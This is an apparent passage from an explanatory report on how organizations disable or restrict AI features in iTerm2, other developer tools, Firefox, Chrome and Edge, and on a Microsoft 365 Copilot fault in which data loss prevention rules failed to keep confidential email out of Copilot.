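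The administrator has separate switches for agent sessions, employees' Cowork activity, and the value estimates. Employees can use their profile to turn off classification of their own Cowork activity, but not of agent sessions. The administrator can also keep the feature off for Cowork activity until an employee opts in. Microsoft didn't make this the default, although doing so would have answered much of the objection.

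Classification stops within about a day of being turned off. Microsoft then hides the existing results but does not delete them, so an employer that has promised its staff it would keep no such records can't fulfill that promise just by turning classification off.

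## iTerm2: moving AI into a separately installed plugin

iTerm2 is a free, open-source terminal for macOS, a program in which developers type commands to their own computer or to servers elsewhere. In May 2024 its developer, George Nachman, added AI features that did nothing until the user supplied a key for OpenAI's paid service. Some users objected that their employers could not accept even that. Within days, Nachman had moved a necessary part of the AI code into a plugin that people have to install separately.

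### The AI features in version 3.5

Nachman released version 3.5 on May 20, and the notice on iTerm2's website (2024) listed "ChatGPT integration" among several new features. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quoted the release notes, which describe two AI functions.

The first writes commands. The user types a request in plain English, such as "get the last two fields from a CSV", and selects "Engage Artificial Intelligence". By default, iTerm2 sends OpenAI only the request and basic information about the user's system. It then displays the suggested command, which runs only if the user presses another shortcut.

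The second function, Codecierge, guides the user through a task by watching the terminal. It warned users that, while running, it would send everything in the terminal to OpenAI, and told them not to send confidential information. Users could also let it run commands by itself, after a warning that it might delete files.

Both functions were opt-in because neither worked without a key, but version 3.5.0 had no switch to turn them off. A commenter in another Hacker News thread searched the settings for a checkbox and found only fields for the key, the prompt, the model and a limit on length. The settings had no note that an empty key field kept the AI off.

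The program also didn't check whether the key was valid, so it treated any text in the field, even a single space, as a key. Some users claimed to have network recordings of iTerm2 sending all their terminal activity to OpenAI. A commenter on Hacker News who had received several such warnings wrote that the recordings came from copies with an invalid key, not an empty field. Even with an invalid key, someone had to use an AI function before iTerm2 sent anything.

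A small risk of accidental disclosure remained because people typed AI requests into the composer, an existing box for editing a command before running it. If the key field contained a stray character, choosing the wrong menu item could have sent the composer's text to OpenAI.

### Why some workplaces objected

By May 23, a user had opened an issue on the project's tracker asking for a build without ChatGPT integration. According to Best of AI's summary of the issue, *Provide a build without ChatGPT integration* (2024), the user feared that iTerm2 might send everything they typed to someone else's server or run random commands. The user wanted a terminal with no remote communication, including web search and remote autocomplete.

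The blog post *AI Is Not Ready For The World* (2024) quotes a user who used iTerm2 at work to control production systems with restrictions on data use, and who called even the risk of sending data to third parties "a complete dealbreaker". Another user, whose job often involved logging in to systems with highly sensitive data, planned to stop using iTerm2 because it had no explicit way to disable the AI.

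Nachman replied that maintaining two versions of the program would be "a pain", but that evidence of real company bans would persuade him. He asked to hear from people whose employers banned any program with opt-in AI, if the problem could not be solved with mobile device management (MDM), software that lets an administrator control the settings on company machines.

At least one Hacker News commenter reported such a ban. Their company had just withdrawn approval for every version of iTerm2, including old ones without AI, and staff had to move to Apple's built-in Terminal. The company already monitored outbound connections and blocked unapproved ones, but its lawyers still distinguished between a general-purpose tool that someone might misuse and a component built to send data to a third party. The commenter called the decision "overkill".

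These accounts are anonymous, and nobody counted how many companies banned the program. But they show why an opt-in feature can fail a review even when it works as described. A company's rule against software that integrates with AI may apply even when the integration is off.

### How the plugin works

By May 24, Nachman had a test version that used a plugin. Ordinary users got the plugin in version 3.5.1, which was out by June 12, when Developer Herald's *Navigating iTerm 3.5.1* (2024) discussed it. Nachman said he wanted people who dislike AI to be sure that none would run by accident, and developers at "restrictive but technically incompetent organizations" to be able to keep using iTerm2. He meant employers that ban anything capable of leaking data but haven't set up MDM.

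According to the plugin page on iTerm2's website, the plugin lets iTerm2 make network requests for its AI features. It is separate so that there is "no way to accidentally send information from the terminal over the network". Users download it and put it in the Mac's Applications folder, where iTerm2 finds it automatically. They don't have to open it.

Qiita's *iTerm2のAIプラグインを試してみた* (2024), a Japanese walkthrough, shows that without the plugin, the "Engage Artificial Intelligence" command is still in the menu but opens a settings page with the message "Plugin not found" and an Install button that leads to the download. After installing the plugin, the user has to tick "Enable generative AI features", an explicit switch that version 3.5.0 lacked, and enter a key.

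Nachman first built the plugin as a small program that ran separately from iTerm2. According to Hacker News users who discussed the code, iTerm2 started the plugin only after checking its digital signature, which shows who made a piece of software. The two programs then exchanged structured text. To replace the plugin with a different program, an attacker would have needed to sign that program with the same certificate as iTerm2.

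Nachman later replaced that program with a signed script. The list of changed files in iTerm2's *Use javascript for AI plugin to avoid code signing races* shows that he deleted the plugin's file for web requests, added a 42-line script to the plugin, and added a file called "JSFetch" to the main program. The file names suggest that iTerm2 now runs the script itself and gives it a function for fetching data from the internet. If so, the main program again contains code that can make the connection, and the plugin contains the instructions for using it.

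Much of the other AI code is still in iTerm2 itself. In a 2026 Google Groups discussion about a fault in AI Chat, a newer feature, the code that needed fixing was in iTerm2's own source files. The AI can't run without the plugin, but because iTerm2 still contains AI code, the change doesn't fully satisfy the user quoted on Hacker News who wanted "a binary that doesn't have this capability in it at all".

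### The administrator's setting

During the dispute, a Hacker News commenter writing as the developer, Nachman, said the next release would also let administrators of managed environments disable all generative AI features.

Administrators have had trouble using it. In *Disable AI assisted chat in iTerm2* (2025), a thread on the forum of the MDM software company Hexnode, an administrator of more than 100 Macs reported that several scripts and configuration profiles (files of settings that administrators can apply to managed Macs) had not worked. A Hexnode employee answered that the right profile would disable the AI once users quit and reopened iTerm2, but the administrator did not report whether it worked. On the forum of Jamf, another MDM company, an administrator asked for a working profile and got no reply.

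Keeping the plugin off company machines is easier to understand and check. The plugin appears in the Applications folder as "iTermAI.app", so an administrator can search for it with the tool that lists installed programs. To check version 3.5.0, they would have had to look for a key in every user's settings.

### Is an inactive feature a risk?

Defenders of version 3.5.0 argued that it added no new danger. One wrote on Hacker News that it had the "exact same risk profile" as someone visiting OpenAI's website, and that a company could block both on its network. Others pointed out that a terminal exists to run other programs, including curl, which can send data over the internet. They argued that anyone who distrusted Nachman's inactive AI code had no reason to trust the rest of his program.

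The comparison with a website works for the command writer, which sends what a person types into it. It is weaker for Codecierge, which was designed to send whatever appeared in the terminal while it was running. An employee who started it for a harmless task and then opened a customer database could have sent the customers' records to OpenAI without meaning to.

The argument about trust is also incomplete, because a user can believe that Nachman is honest and still worry about a bug or a later change of default. One commenter on Hacker News saw no technical difference between the two designs but thought a plugin made it harder for "default-off to turn into default-on". GitHub's 2026 changes to unconfigured Copilot policies show that this worry was reasonable, though iTerm2 has given little cause for it. Its October 2025 release notes still refer to the AI plugin as something users install.

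Critics of the built-in version also worried about careless or hurried staff. One Hacker News commenter wrote that security departments in regulated companies constantly ask employees not to share data with AI models, while junior and temporary staff feel pressure to work faster. The commenter thought such a company would do better to ban the program than rely on each employee's judgment. Another commenter stressed how long a security team needs to confirm that a feature is harmless. Checking whether a plugin is installed takes much less time than studying how a built-in feature behaves.

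The table compares what the different protections do in four situations.

| Situation | Key field in version 3.5.0 | Missing plugin | Network block on AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stray character in the key field, then a wrong menu choice | Text could leave the machine | Nothing leaves | The request fails |
| An employee decides to use iTerm2's AI | They need a key | They need the plugin, the checkbox and usually a key | The request fails on networks the company controls |
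| An employee pastes terminal text into a chatbot | No protection | No protection | The request fails if the company has blocked that chatbot |
| An employee runs a separate AI tool in the terminal | No protection | No protection | The request fails if the company has blocked that tool's service |

A network block covers more situations, but it takes more work than its supporters suggested. iTerm2 now works with many AI suppliers and with any compatible address a user enters, so blocking OpenAI alone is not enough. A company that allows OpenAI for other work would need a firewall that distinguishes between programs, because blocking OpenAI's address would stop that work too. It would also still have to deal with laptops used outside the office.

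Leaving the plugin uninstalled gives the best protection against accidents, including on a laptop at home. It does little to stop an employee who wants the feature. Unless the company prevents staff from adding programs, they can install the plugin with one command through Homebrew, a tool for installing Mac software. A company that only blocks unapproved programs from launching may not stop this plugin, because iTerm2 seems to read the plugin's script without launching the plugin itself.

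The two protections work best together for a company with confidential data. But the plugin also helps companies that can't manage a detailed network block, which were the ones Nachman had in mind.

### What an installed plugin allows

An organization that approves the plugin now allows more than it would have in 2024. Version 3.6, released in September 2025, added AI Chat, an assistant that can interact with the terminal if the user permits it. According to iTerm2's *Stable Releases*, users can also choose a "recommended model" setting that switches to new models automatically.

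iTerm2's *AI Chat*, the current documentation, describes separate permissions for viewing the terminal, running commands, writing files and other actions. Each can be "never", "ask" or "always". If a user sets viewing to "always", iTerm2 attaches the visible screen to every message in that chat. An "orchestration" chat goes further and can by default read every open session, although it has to ask before typing in one. A developer might have a test server open in one window and a customer's server in another, and this kind of chat could read both.

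These features arrive through updates to iTerm2 itself, so a company that approved the plugin for writing commands should review iTerm2's release notes as well as the plugin's. Companies that never allowed the plugin don't need to examine each new AI Chat function as closely.

The plugin's absence also doesn't rule out other AI tools in the terminal. In May 2026 a user asked on iTerm2's mailing list why the program had started prompting them to try an integration with the coding agent Claude Code, and Nachman replied with draft instructions (Mailer, 2026, *What does the new Claude Code integration actually do?*). A setup wizard turns on an interface that lets scripts control iTerm2 and adds a small status reporter to Claude Code's settings. The user has to choose to install the integration and can remove it from the same menu. But Claude Code is a separate program with its own connection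 to Anthropic, so an administrator who searches only for "iTermAI.app" won't find it.

### The costs of a separate plugin

The developer has to maintain and distribute a second piece of software. Soon after the change, a user reported that the plugin's download link led to a missing page (GitLab, *iTerm AI plugin download link 404s*). Nachman also had to rewrite the plugin to avoid "code signing races", presumably the risk of someone swapping the file between the signature check and the launch. This is a burden for a free program with one main maintainer, though probably a smaller one than maintaining a complete second version of iTerm2.

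Fewer people may find a feature that they have to install. cask.news' *iTerm2 AI Plugin* (2026) counted about 2,500 Homebrew installs in a year. That count excludes downloads from iTerm2's website, so it can't show how many people use the AI. The menu command and Install button make the plugin easier to discover, including for employees whose company doesn't want them to have it.

The plugin also limited which AI tools a user could connect to iTerm2. At the time of GitLab's *Custom AI generation command*, it worked only with services that followed OpenAI's format. A user with access to GitHub Copilot asked for the plugin to call Copilot's command-line tool. The user could run Copilot directly in the terminal but preferred iTerm2's interface. The limitation may not have come from making the plugin separate, since a built-in feature could have had it too.

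The main drawback for people who want AI in iTerm2 is a short extra installation. If the feature had stayed in the main program, every cautious company would have had to investigate it or ban iTerm2. Leaving the extra step to those who want AI seems fairer, especially since many people need iTerm2 for work unrelated to AI.

### How other developer tools handle it

Few tools keep AI code as separate as iTerm2 does. This is how four others compare.

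| Tool | Is the AI code present? | Is it active by default? | Can an administrator block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTerm2 | Mostly, but it can't send AI requests without the plugin | No | Yes, by keeping the plugin off machines, and reportedly with a configuration profile |
| Atuin | Yes, unless someone builds a version without it | No | By distributing a version without it |
| JetBrains AI Assistant | In a plugin, though a user reports that some AI parts can't be removed | Not on a new installation, according to JetBrains | Yes, through its central management service |
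| Zed | Yes | Available unless someone turns it off | By distributing a settings file, which developers can usually edit |
| VS Code | Yes | Available, but Copilot needs a GitHub account | Yes, by policy |

**Atuin** is a tool that searches and synchronizes a developer's command history. Its developers had turned down requests for AI before adding it in version 18.13. Atuin's *Project scope, AI, and some general thoughts* explains that the models of 2026 are much more accurate than those of 2024, and that AI agents now run many commands with little supervision. Users enable the AI in a configuration file or accept it in a setup wizard. Anyone who doesn't want the code at all can leave it out when compiling the program from source. That gives a stronger guarantee than iTerm2's plugin, but only to organizations willing to build and update their own copy.

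JetBrains asks users to install its AI Assistant plugin and then activate it, according to its *AI Assistant 2026.2 Help*. But in JetBrains' *How do I remove AL from PyCharm permanently?*, a user of PyCharm, its Python editor, complained that after an upgrade to version 2025.3.1, some AI parts could no longer be uninstalled and others they had disabled were back on. The support reply said that AI Assistant should not be enabled on a fresh installation, which doesn't answer a complaint about an upgrade. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but a plugin protects a company only while the vendor keeps it out of the main product.

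Administrators who use JetBrains' central management service can disable or enable AI Assistant for their developers. Enabling it installs, configures and activates the plugin automatically, according to JetBrains' *IDE Services Cloud Help*. In such a company, the plugin's presence on a machine reflects the administrator's choice rather than the developer's.

In July 2025, Zed, a code editor with AI built in, added a switch that turns off all its AI features (Rudra, 2025, *AI-focused Open Source Code Editor Zed Lets You Disable All AI Features*). It resembles Firefox's switch for AI features. The AI code stays on the machine, so the protection depends on the setting covering every AI function. On August 5, Zed (2025) released a fix for how the setting, "disable_ai", affected edit predictions, which suggest changes as a developer works. The release note does not make clear whether the switch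 had turned off too much or too little.

**VS Code** has moved in the opposite direction from iTerm2. Copilot began as an extension that developers installed, but Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would move parts of the Copilot Chat extension into the editor. Developers can disable and hide the AI features with a setting. Administrators can use the policy that keeps AI off until the user signs in with an approved organization's account. As more of Copilot becomes part of the editor, administrators can learn less from a list of installed extensions about whether a machine can use AI, so they have to check that the policy is in force.

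## Firefox: one switch that blocks present and future AI features

Mozilla builds AI features into its Firefox browser, as iTerm2's developer first did with his terminal, but gives users a single switch to block them all. In December 2025, many users objected when Mozilla's new chief executive presented plans to turn Firefox into an "AI browser". Mozilla promised a way to block the features, which people called a kill switch. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026) announced the switch on February 2, and it arrived with Firefox 148 on February 24. It is labeled "Block AI enhancements" in Firefox's settings.

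Before the switch existed, users who wanted no AI had to edit Firefox's hidden preferences, and even that could fail. On Mozilla's bug tracker, julienw reported that one preference looked like a master setting but left the AI chatbot in the sidebar (*browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*).

### How the switch works

The AI controls covered five features at launch. Firefox could translate web pages, describe images in PDFs for people who can't see them, suggest names for tab groups and tabs to add to them, and show key points from a linked page before the user opened it. It could also display a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in the sidebar.

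Each AI feature has three possible states. "Available" means that the user can see the feature and start using it, "Enabled" means that they have opted in, and "Blocked" means that Firefox hides the feature and doesn't let them use it. Turning on "Block AI enhancements" blocks all current AI features and any that Mozilla adds later. It also stops pop-ups that promote them.

Users can still make exceptions. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* explains that a user can turn on the switch and then set translations back to "Available" or "Enabled", while future features stay blocked. The switch is therefore the default for every AI feature the user hasn't set separately. Mozilla promises these choices will stay in place when Firefox updates.

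Blocking a feature also deletes any AI model that Firefox has downloaded for it, along with the record that the user had opted in. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, the Firefox product manager stef told users that Firefox downloads a model only when someone first uses a feature that needs it. When a user asked whether Firefox would remove the underlying AI software too, stef mentioned only the model, the opt-in and the visible controls. The rest of the AI code apparently stays in the browser, so the switch separates AI from the browser less than iTerm2's plugin separates it from iTerm2. Another user in the thread thought the AI should have been an extension for that reason.

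### Is AI off by default?

News coverage conflicted on whether Firefox's AI features are on by default. The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, described Mozilla's AI plans as "fully opt-in" in *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). Techlore, a privacy site, warned about features that "ship on by default".

By Mozilla's account, Firefox shows its AI features by default, but users must opt in to use them. The blocking switch is off in a new installation, so users may get prompts to try the features. The features start as "Available", and stef wrote that "nothing runs or downloads" in that state.

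In a workplace, however, employees are the ones who opt in. If the administrator does nothing, anyone on the staff can open the sidebar chatbot and paste in a contract. The organization therefore has to opt out to prevent use of the features, even though Firefox doesn't start them by itself.

### What Mozilla counts as AI

The controls cover generative AI, which Mozilla describes as using large-scale models for tools such as chatbots and image generators. They don't cover what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning, meaning systems that classify, rank or personalize. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* notes that browsers have used such systems for a while.

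The switch also has no effect on websites or search engines. An employee whose sidebar chatbot is blocked can open the same chatbot in an ordinary tab. The switch affects extensions that use the AI Firefox provides, but an extension can still send a page's text to an outside AI service. An organization that wants to stop this has to control which extensions its staff install.

Mozilla doesn't mention telemetry in its description of the switch, so an administrator shouldn't expect "Block AI enhancements" to stop Firefox's usage reports.

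### Locking the controls for a whole organization

Administrators could turn off Firefox's AI before ordinary users could. Mozilla introduced a policy for businesses and schools in Firefox 144 after administrators and users asked for one, according to Windows Report's *Firefox now lets you disable AI*. This older policy, documented in Mozilla's *GenerativeAI*, can disable generative AI features by default and stop employees from changing that setting.

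When the new switch arrived, the older policy didn't control it and no longer covered every AI feature. In sopsal's *Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*, on Mozilla's bug tracker, a tester found that no policy could block the AI descriptions of PDF images. For a while, administrators had no policy that blocked all of Firefox's AI features across their organization's machines, though a home user could block them with one click.

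In *Mozilla Firefox* (2026), a thread on the forum of the device management company Jamf, an administrator asked on March 2 how to manage the AI controls centrally. The accepted answer used the older policy to block three features by name but left the policy's general "Enabled" value at "true". Those settings would not have blocked features that Mozilla added later.

To fix this, Mozilla created a second policy, AIControls, which does control the switch. Firefox 149 shipped without it, and mkaply reported "pushback from enterprise folks" in *Introduce a new policy that maps directly to the AI controls*. Mozilla then added the policy in a smaller update, 149.0.2, rather than waiting for the next full version. Organizations on Firefox's Extended Support Release (ESR), which gets new features less often, had to wait for version 153.

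According to Mozilla's *AIControls*, an administrator can use the policy to make each feature "available" or "blocked" and can lock the choice so that employees can't change it. A value called "Default" applies to every listed feature that the administrator hasn't set separately. A company can therefore block and lock everything with "Default" and add one line that leaves translations available.

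"Default" is slightly less certain to block future features than the user's switch is. Mozilla says it covers the features on the policy's list, and makes no explicit promise about features not yet listed. But the policy controls the same switch that Mozilla says blocks future features, and Mozilla has kept extending the list, which now has eight features, including speech recognition and, from version 162, AI-generated custom widgets. "Default" therefore very probably blocks a new feature when it arrives, though a cautious administrator would test this on one machine.

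### Smart Window and Firefox on phones

Smart Window, an AI assistant that wasn't among the original five features, was the first serious test of the promise about future features. It is also the most sensitive of Firefox's AI features. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, it is opt-in, learns how a person uses the web, and collects browsing information that Mozilla processes. eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026) lists it among the features the AI controls can block, so Mozilla kept its promise in this case.

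Mozilla's policy reference describes the Smart Window setting as controlling "AI-powered window arrangement features", but Smart Window is an assistant that processes the browsing of employees who turn it on. An administrator who blocks features one at a time and relies on that description might leave it available.

Mozilla brought AI controls to Firefox for Android and iOS on May 19 (*AI controls are here for Firefox mobile*). They cover translations, Shake to Summarize (which summarizes a page when the user shakes the phone), and, on Android, voice search. But eWeek found no documentation of a policy for administrators to enforce these choices on phones.

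Some of the phone features send data off the device. On an iPhone 15 Pro or later with iOS 26, Firefox uses Apple's AI to summarize pages. On other supported devices, it uses a model on Mozilla's servers. An employee who shakes an older phone while reading an internal company page could therefore send the page's text to Mozilla, even if the employer has locked AI off on every laptop.

### Chrome: one default for a list of features

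Chrome's GenAiDefaultSettings policy sets one default for new and existing AI features. An administrator can allow the features and let Google use the data to improve its models, allow them but bar Google from using the data that way, or block them. Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise* (2025) says administrators can expect new capabilities to launch with the controls they have selected.

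Chrome's default AI policy may not block every AI feature. Code from Chromium (2024), the open-source project behind Chrome, applies the default to a list of AI policies, except those that already have their own value. If an administrator once explicitly allowed Tab Compare, which compares information across tabs, and later sets the default to block AI, Tab Compare stays on. The default also wouldn't apply to a new feature if Google didn't add its policy to the list.

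Chrome's master default is also available only to organizations that manage the browser through Google's Admin console. A company that uses another firm's tools has to set each AI policy separately. If it does nothing, many of Chrome's AI features are allowed and Google may use the data to improve its models. Google turns off that use of the data by default for browsers managed through its console.

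When Google extended its Gemini assistant in Chrome in early 2026, it told administrators that the feature was "ON by default" unless they had already disabled Gemini (Google, 2026). Setting the master default to block AI also blocks Gemini in Chrome, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. If the administrator leaves it unset, Gemini is allowed.

Some organizations require an explicit setting for an individual feature. Tenable's *DISA STIG Google Chrome Current Windows v2r11.audit*, a file for checking computers against a US defense security standard, requires administrators to set the policy for AI in Chrome's developer tools to "Do not allow". An auditor can easily check such a setting, but each new feature needs its own requirement.

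### Edge: many settings with different defaults

Microsoft's Edge comes closest to having a separate switch for every AI feature. Its "Enable Copilot" policy works only on Android and iOS, according to CloudInfra, a site for IT administrators. On Windows and macOS, administrators need several other policies, including ones for Copilot's access to the open page, its icon, and its use of browsing history. Separate policies control AI search of the browser's history and the automatic download of a local AI model.

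In Edge, the effect of leaving a policy unconfigured depends on the policy. Sharing browsing history with Copilot's search is on by default, though employees can turn it off. Employees can also turn on "Browsing with Copilot", which is off by default. An administrator has to look up each policy to know what its default permits.

The list of policies also doesn't show which features are in use. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Edge AI History Search Raises New Privacy Questions for IT Teams* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft still listed its policy for AI history search, although the company had reportedly paused the feature.

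Microsoft has acknowledged that Edge's policies are "scattered across different settings", and its answer is Connected Feature Control. This is one policy for features that use cloud services, whether or not they involve AI. It has three modes:

- **Off** leaves all these features enabled. The name refers to the control, so an administrator who selects "Off" to turn off the features gets the opposite.
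- **Level 1** allows only features that Microsoft classifies as "sensitive content aware".
- **Level 2** also requires them to meet stricter standards for handling data.

Microsoft's *Configure and manage connected experiences with Edge Connected Feature Control (CFC)* (2025) describes the control as a public preview for Windows that is off by default. Sorting features by how they handle data is arguably more useful to an organization than sorting them by whether they use AI. But a new AI feature that meets Microsoft's standards would presumably be on even at Level 2, so the control can't replace a kill switch.

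The table compares what happens in the three desktop browsers when a new AI feature arrives.

| Browser | Master setting | If the administrator has set nothing | If the master setting blocks AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | "Default" in the AIControls policy | Employees see the feature and can opt in | Blocked, provided Mozilla includes it in the AI controls |
| Chrome | GenAiDefaultSettings, only through Google's Admin console | Usually allowed | Blocked, provided its policy is on Google's list and has no value of its own |
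| Edge | No single setting for all AI on desktop | Depends on the feature | Not applicable, though Connected Feature Control may block it |

### Why future features matter most

An administrator can block a browser's existing AI features one by one, so for those features a master switch mostly saves time. Individual settings can't block features that don't exist yet. Without a switch that also covers future features, an organization has to keep watching for new ones and act before employees start using them.

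Chrome gains new AI features every few releases. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe AI Mode reaching the address bar in Chrome 143, an option to share several open tabs with it in Chrome 145, and an option to add files from Google Drive in Chrome 146. Google also planned to release a new version of Chrome every two weeks. An administrator who relied on individual settings would then have to read about 26 sets of Chrome release notes a year.

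Suppose two companies use Firefox and want to keep AI away from their data. The first blocks and locks only the sidebar chatbot and Smart Window. The second blocks and locks "Default" and makes an exception for translations. Both policies block the chatbot and Smart Window. When custom widgets arrive, employees at the first company can try them if they have access to Firefox Labs, where Mozilla offers experimental features. At the second company, the widgets should stay blocked until the administrator decides otherwise. GitHub's "Disabled" default similarly keeps new Copilot features off until an administrator enables them.

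Blocking chatbots by name can fail even when no new ones are added. Firefox Enterprise, Mozilla's edition for organizations, lets an administrator remove individual chatbots from the sidebar or offer only the company's own. According to Mozilla's *AIChatbot*, the setting for Mistral's chatbot stopped working in Firefox 155 because the chatbot had a new name, and Mozilla didn't add a setting under the new name until version 161. The chatbot could have reappeared in the sidebar after an administrator had removed it, which blocking the whole chatbot feature would have prevented.

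Even a switch that blocks future AI features doesn't cover changes to a feature the organization has already allowed. Firefox 155 added web search to Smart Window through a company called Exa. Organizations that had approved Smart Window got this new supplier without making another decision, much as companies that approved iTerm2's plugin later got AI Chat.

### Objections to the switch

The most common complaint is that people have to turn the switch on. A former Mozilla employee, writing on hidde.blog in December 2025, welcomed a kill switch but wanted Mozilla to "clearly let me opt in" and never undo a refusal. Several users in stef's thread wanted Firefox to block AI by default. One objected to the confirmation screen for blocking AI, and another thought Firefox should ask for confirmation when someone unblocks it.

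Mozilla can answer that each feature already needs the user's agreement. That answer works well for individuals, whose data goes nowhere until they act, but less well for employers, because the agreement comes from the employee. Blocking AI features by default in managed copies of Firefox would solve this, but it would also hide useful tools at organizations that never look at the settings.

Others find a single switch too coarse. Mozilla's exceptions address much of this objection, but whether a feature uses AI is still a poor guide to its risk to an organization's data. Firefox's translation runs on the user's own machine, while Smart Window sends browsing data to Mozilla, and the switch blocks both. If a company blocks everything, an employee might paste a foreign-language contract into a translation website, which would expose more data than the blocked feature would. Labels showing which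 features run locally and which use the cloud, as one user in the thread suggested, would help administrators choose their exceptions.

The strongest objection is that Mozilla decides what the switch covers. Some users asked why it covers translation, which browsers offered long before chatbots, but not systems that rank and personalize content. Mozilla's distinction is reasonable, and so far it has added new generative features to the controls. But an organization that turns on the switch relies on Mozilla to classify each future feature the same way. If Mozilla treated a new feature as traditional machine learning, the feature would run even with the switch on.

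## The Copilot confidential email fault: when a configured restriction is not obeyed

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarized confidential emails even though administrators had set up a rule to prevent it. Microsoft's software failed to apply the rule, so the problem was not a missed notice or a default left on by accident. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

### How labels and rules keep content out of Copilot

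A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that an employee or an automatic process puts on an email or file. Unless the label also encrypts the item, it doesn't stop Copilot by itself. The administrator also needs a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules that block certain uses of data. Microsoft describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The administrator writes a DLP rule for Copilot that names the label.
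2. An employee asks a question, and Copilot searches the material that the employee has permission to open.
3. Microsoft's software compares the labels on the items it finds with the rule.
4. If an item's label matches, Copilot leaves the content out of its answer, though it may still list the item as a source.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked. The blog's author sent a message labeled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

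During the fault, the third or fourth step failed for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those folders despite their labels. The company has not said whether the software failed to read the labels or read them but did not apply the rule.

Encrypting the emails would not have solved this problem. When a label encrypts an item, Copilot can return the text only to someone with the EXTRACT right, which is permission to copy it. But whoever encrypts an item always has that right, so Microsoft says Copilot can always return people's own encrypted content to them. The DLP rule failed in Sent Items and Drafts, where it was needed most because those folders contain mainly email that the user wrote.

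### From the first report to the fix

Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. Microsoft logged it almost two weeks later, on February 3, and began deploying a fix within three hours, according to alerts seen by The Stack, a technology news site. Microsoft later said the fault began on January 21, but The Stack found it unclear whether that was the date of a faulty update or of the first complaints.

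The alert attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. Microsoft first said that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which could simply mean that the summaries were bad. Windows Central quoted fuller wording that did mention the labels and the DLP policy.

On February 18, Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected environments by February 20, so some customers may have had the fault for a month or more. Microsoft later said it had deployed the update to enterprise customers worldwide.

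### What Copilot exposed

Microsoft says Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that users had written and that were in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of Outlook's desktop program. The inbox appears to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in those two folders, including incoming messages. Replies often quote the email they answer, so Copilot could have used a client's confidential words without opening the inbox.

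Microsoft has not disclosed when the error entered its software, how many tenants it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. It also didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had left customers' organizations or crossed boundaries within them.

Office 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or came from a later change. Microsoft had planned to make the DLP rule for labeled email generally available in August 2025, so an error present from the start could have exposed email for about five months before it was reported. The blog also questioned Microsoft's testing, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential email.

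### Microsoft's reply

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's main defense, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The published accounts don't contradict this. Copilot showed employees content from their own mailboxes, which is much less serious than showing it to colleagues or strangers.

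But the DLP rule determines whether Copilot may process an email, regardless of who has the right to open it. If a firm has banned AI summaries of client email, like the accounting firm in the Gmail example, a Copilot summary breaks the ban even when the employee was allowed to read the email. The firm then also has to protect the summary in Copilot's history.

Microsoft partly conceded this point. It said the behavior "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is supposed to exclude protected content. In the same statement, it said that customers' data protection policies had "remained intact". The policies were still in the administrators' settings, but Copilot did not follow them for two folders.

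Access rights are also often broader than an organization realizes. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts' view that the problem with Copilot is how much employees already have permission to see. Someone might mistakenly share a list of planned layoffs with the whole company, and the mistake might go unnoticed until Copilot uses the list in an answer. A label and a DLP rule can keep the list out of Copilot even while the permissions are wrong. The 2026 fault involved people's own email, but Microsoft could truthfully give the same defense if a similar fault exposed the layoff list.

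### One label, different results

Even when the software works as designed, a label can keep a document out of Copilot in one application but not another. In 2024, Microsoft introduced a label setting that stops its office programs from sending a file's content to certain online services, including Copilot. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* found that Copilot's chat app could still find and use a document protected this way. Microsoft (2024) confirmed on its forum that the setting covered only Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) quoted Microsoft documentation to the same effect during the fault.

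Microsoft has since extended the setting to all its online services that analyze content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) listed the change as launched by October. Because the change applies to files in those three programs, administrators should still test Copilot Chat separately.

The setting is also hard to find and has side effects. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026), administrators can configure it only through PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool. It turns off text predictions and suggested replies, as well as some checks for DLP violations in the older version of Outlook.

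DLP rules cover more of Copilot, but they have gaps of their own.

| Content with a label that the rule names | Does the rule keep it out of Copilot? |
|---|---|
| Email sent since January 1, 2025 | Yes |
| Older email | No |
| Calendar invitations | No |
| Office files in SharePoint or OneDrive | Yes |
| Office files stored on a laptop | Yes, since a rollout planned for April and May 2026 |
| Files that an employee uploads with a prompt | No, DLP checks only the typed text |
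| Files that Channel Agent, an assistant in Teams, summarizes | No |

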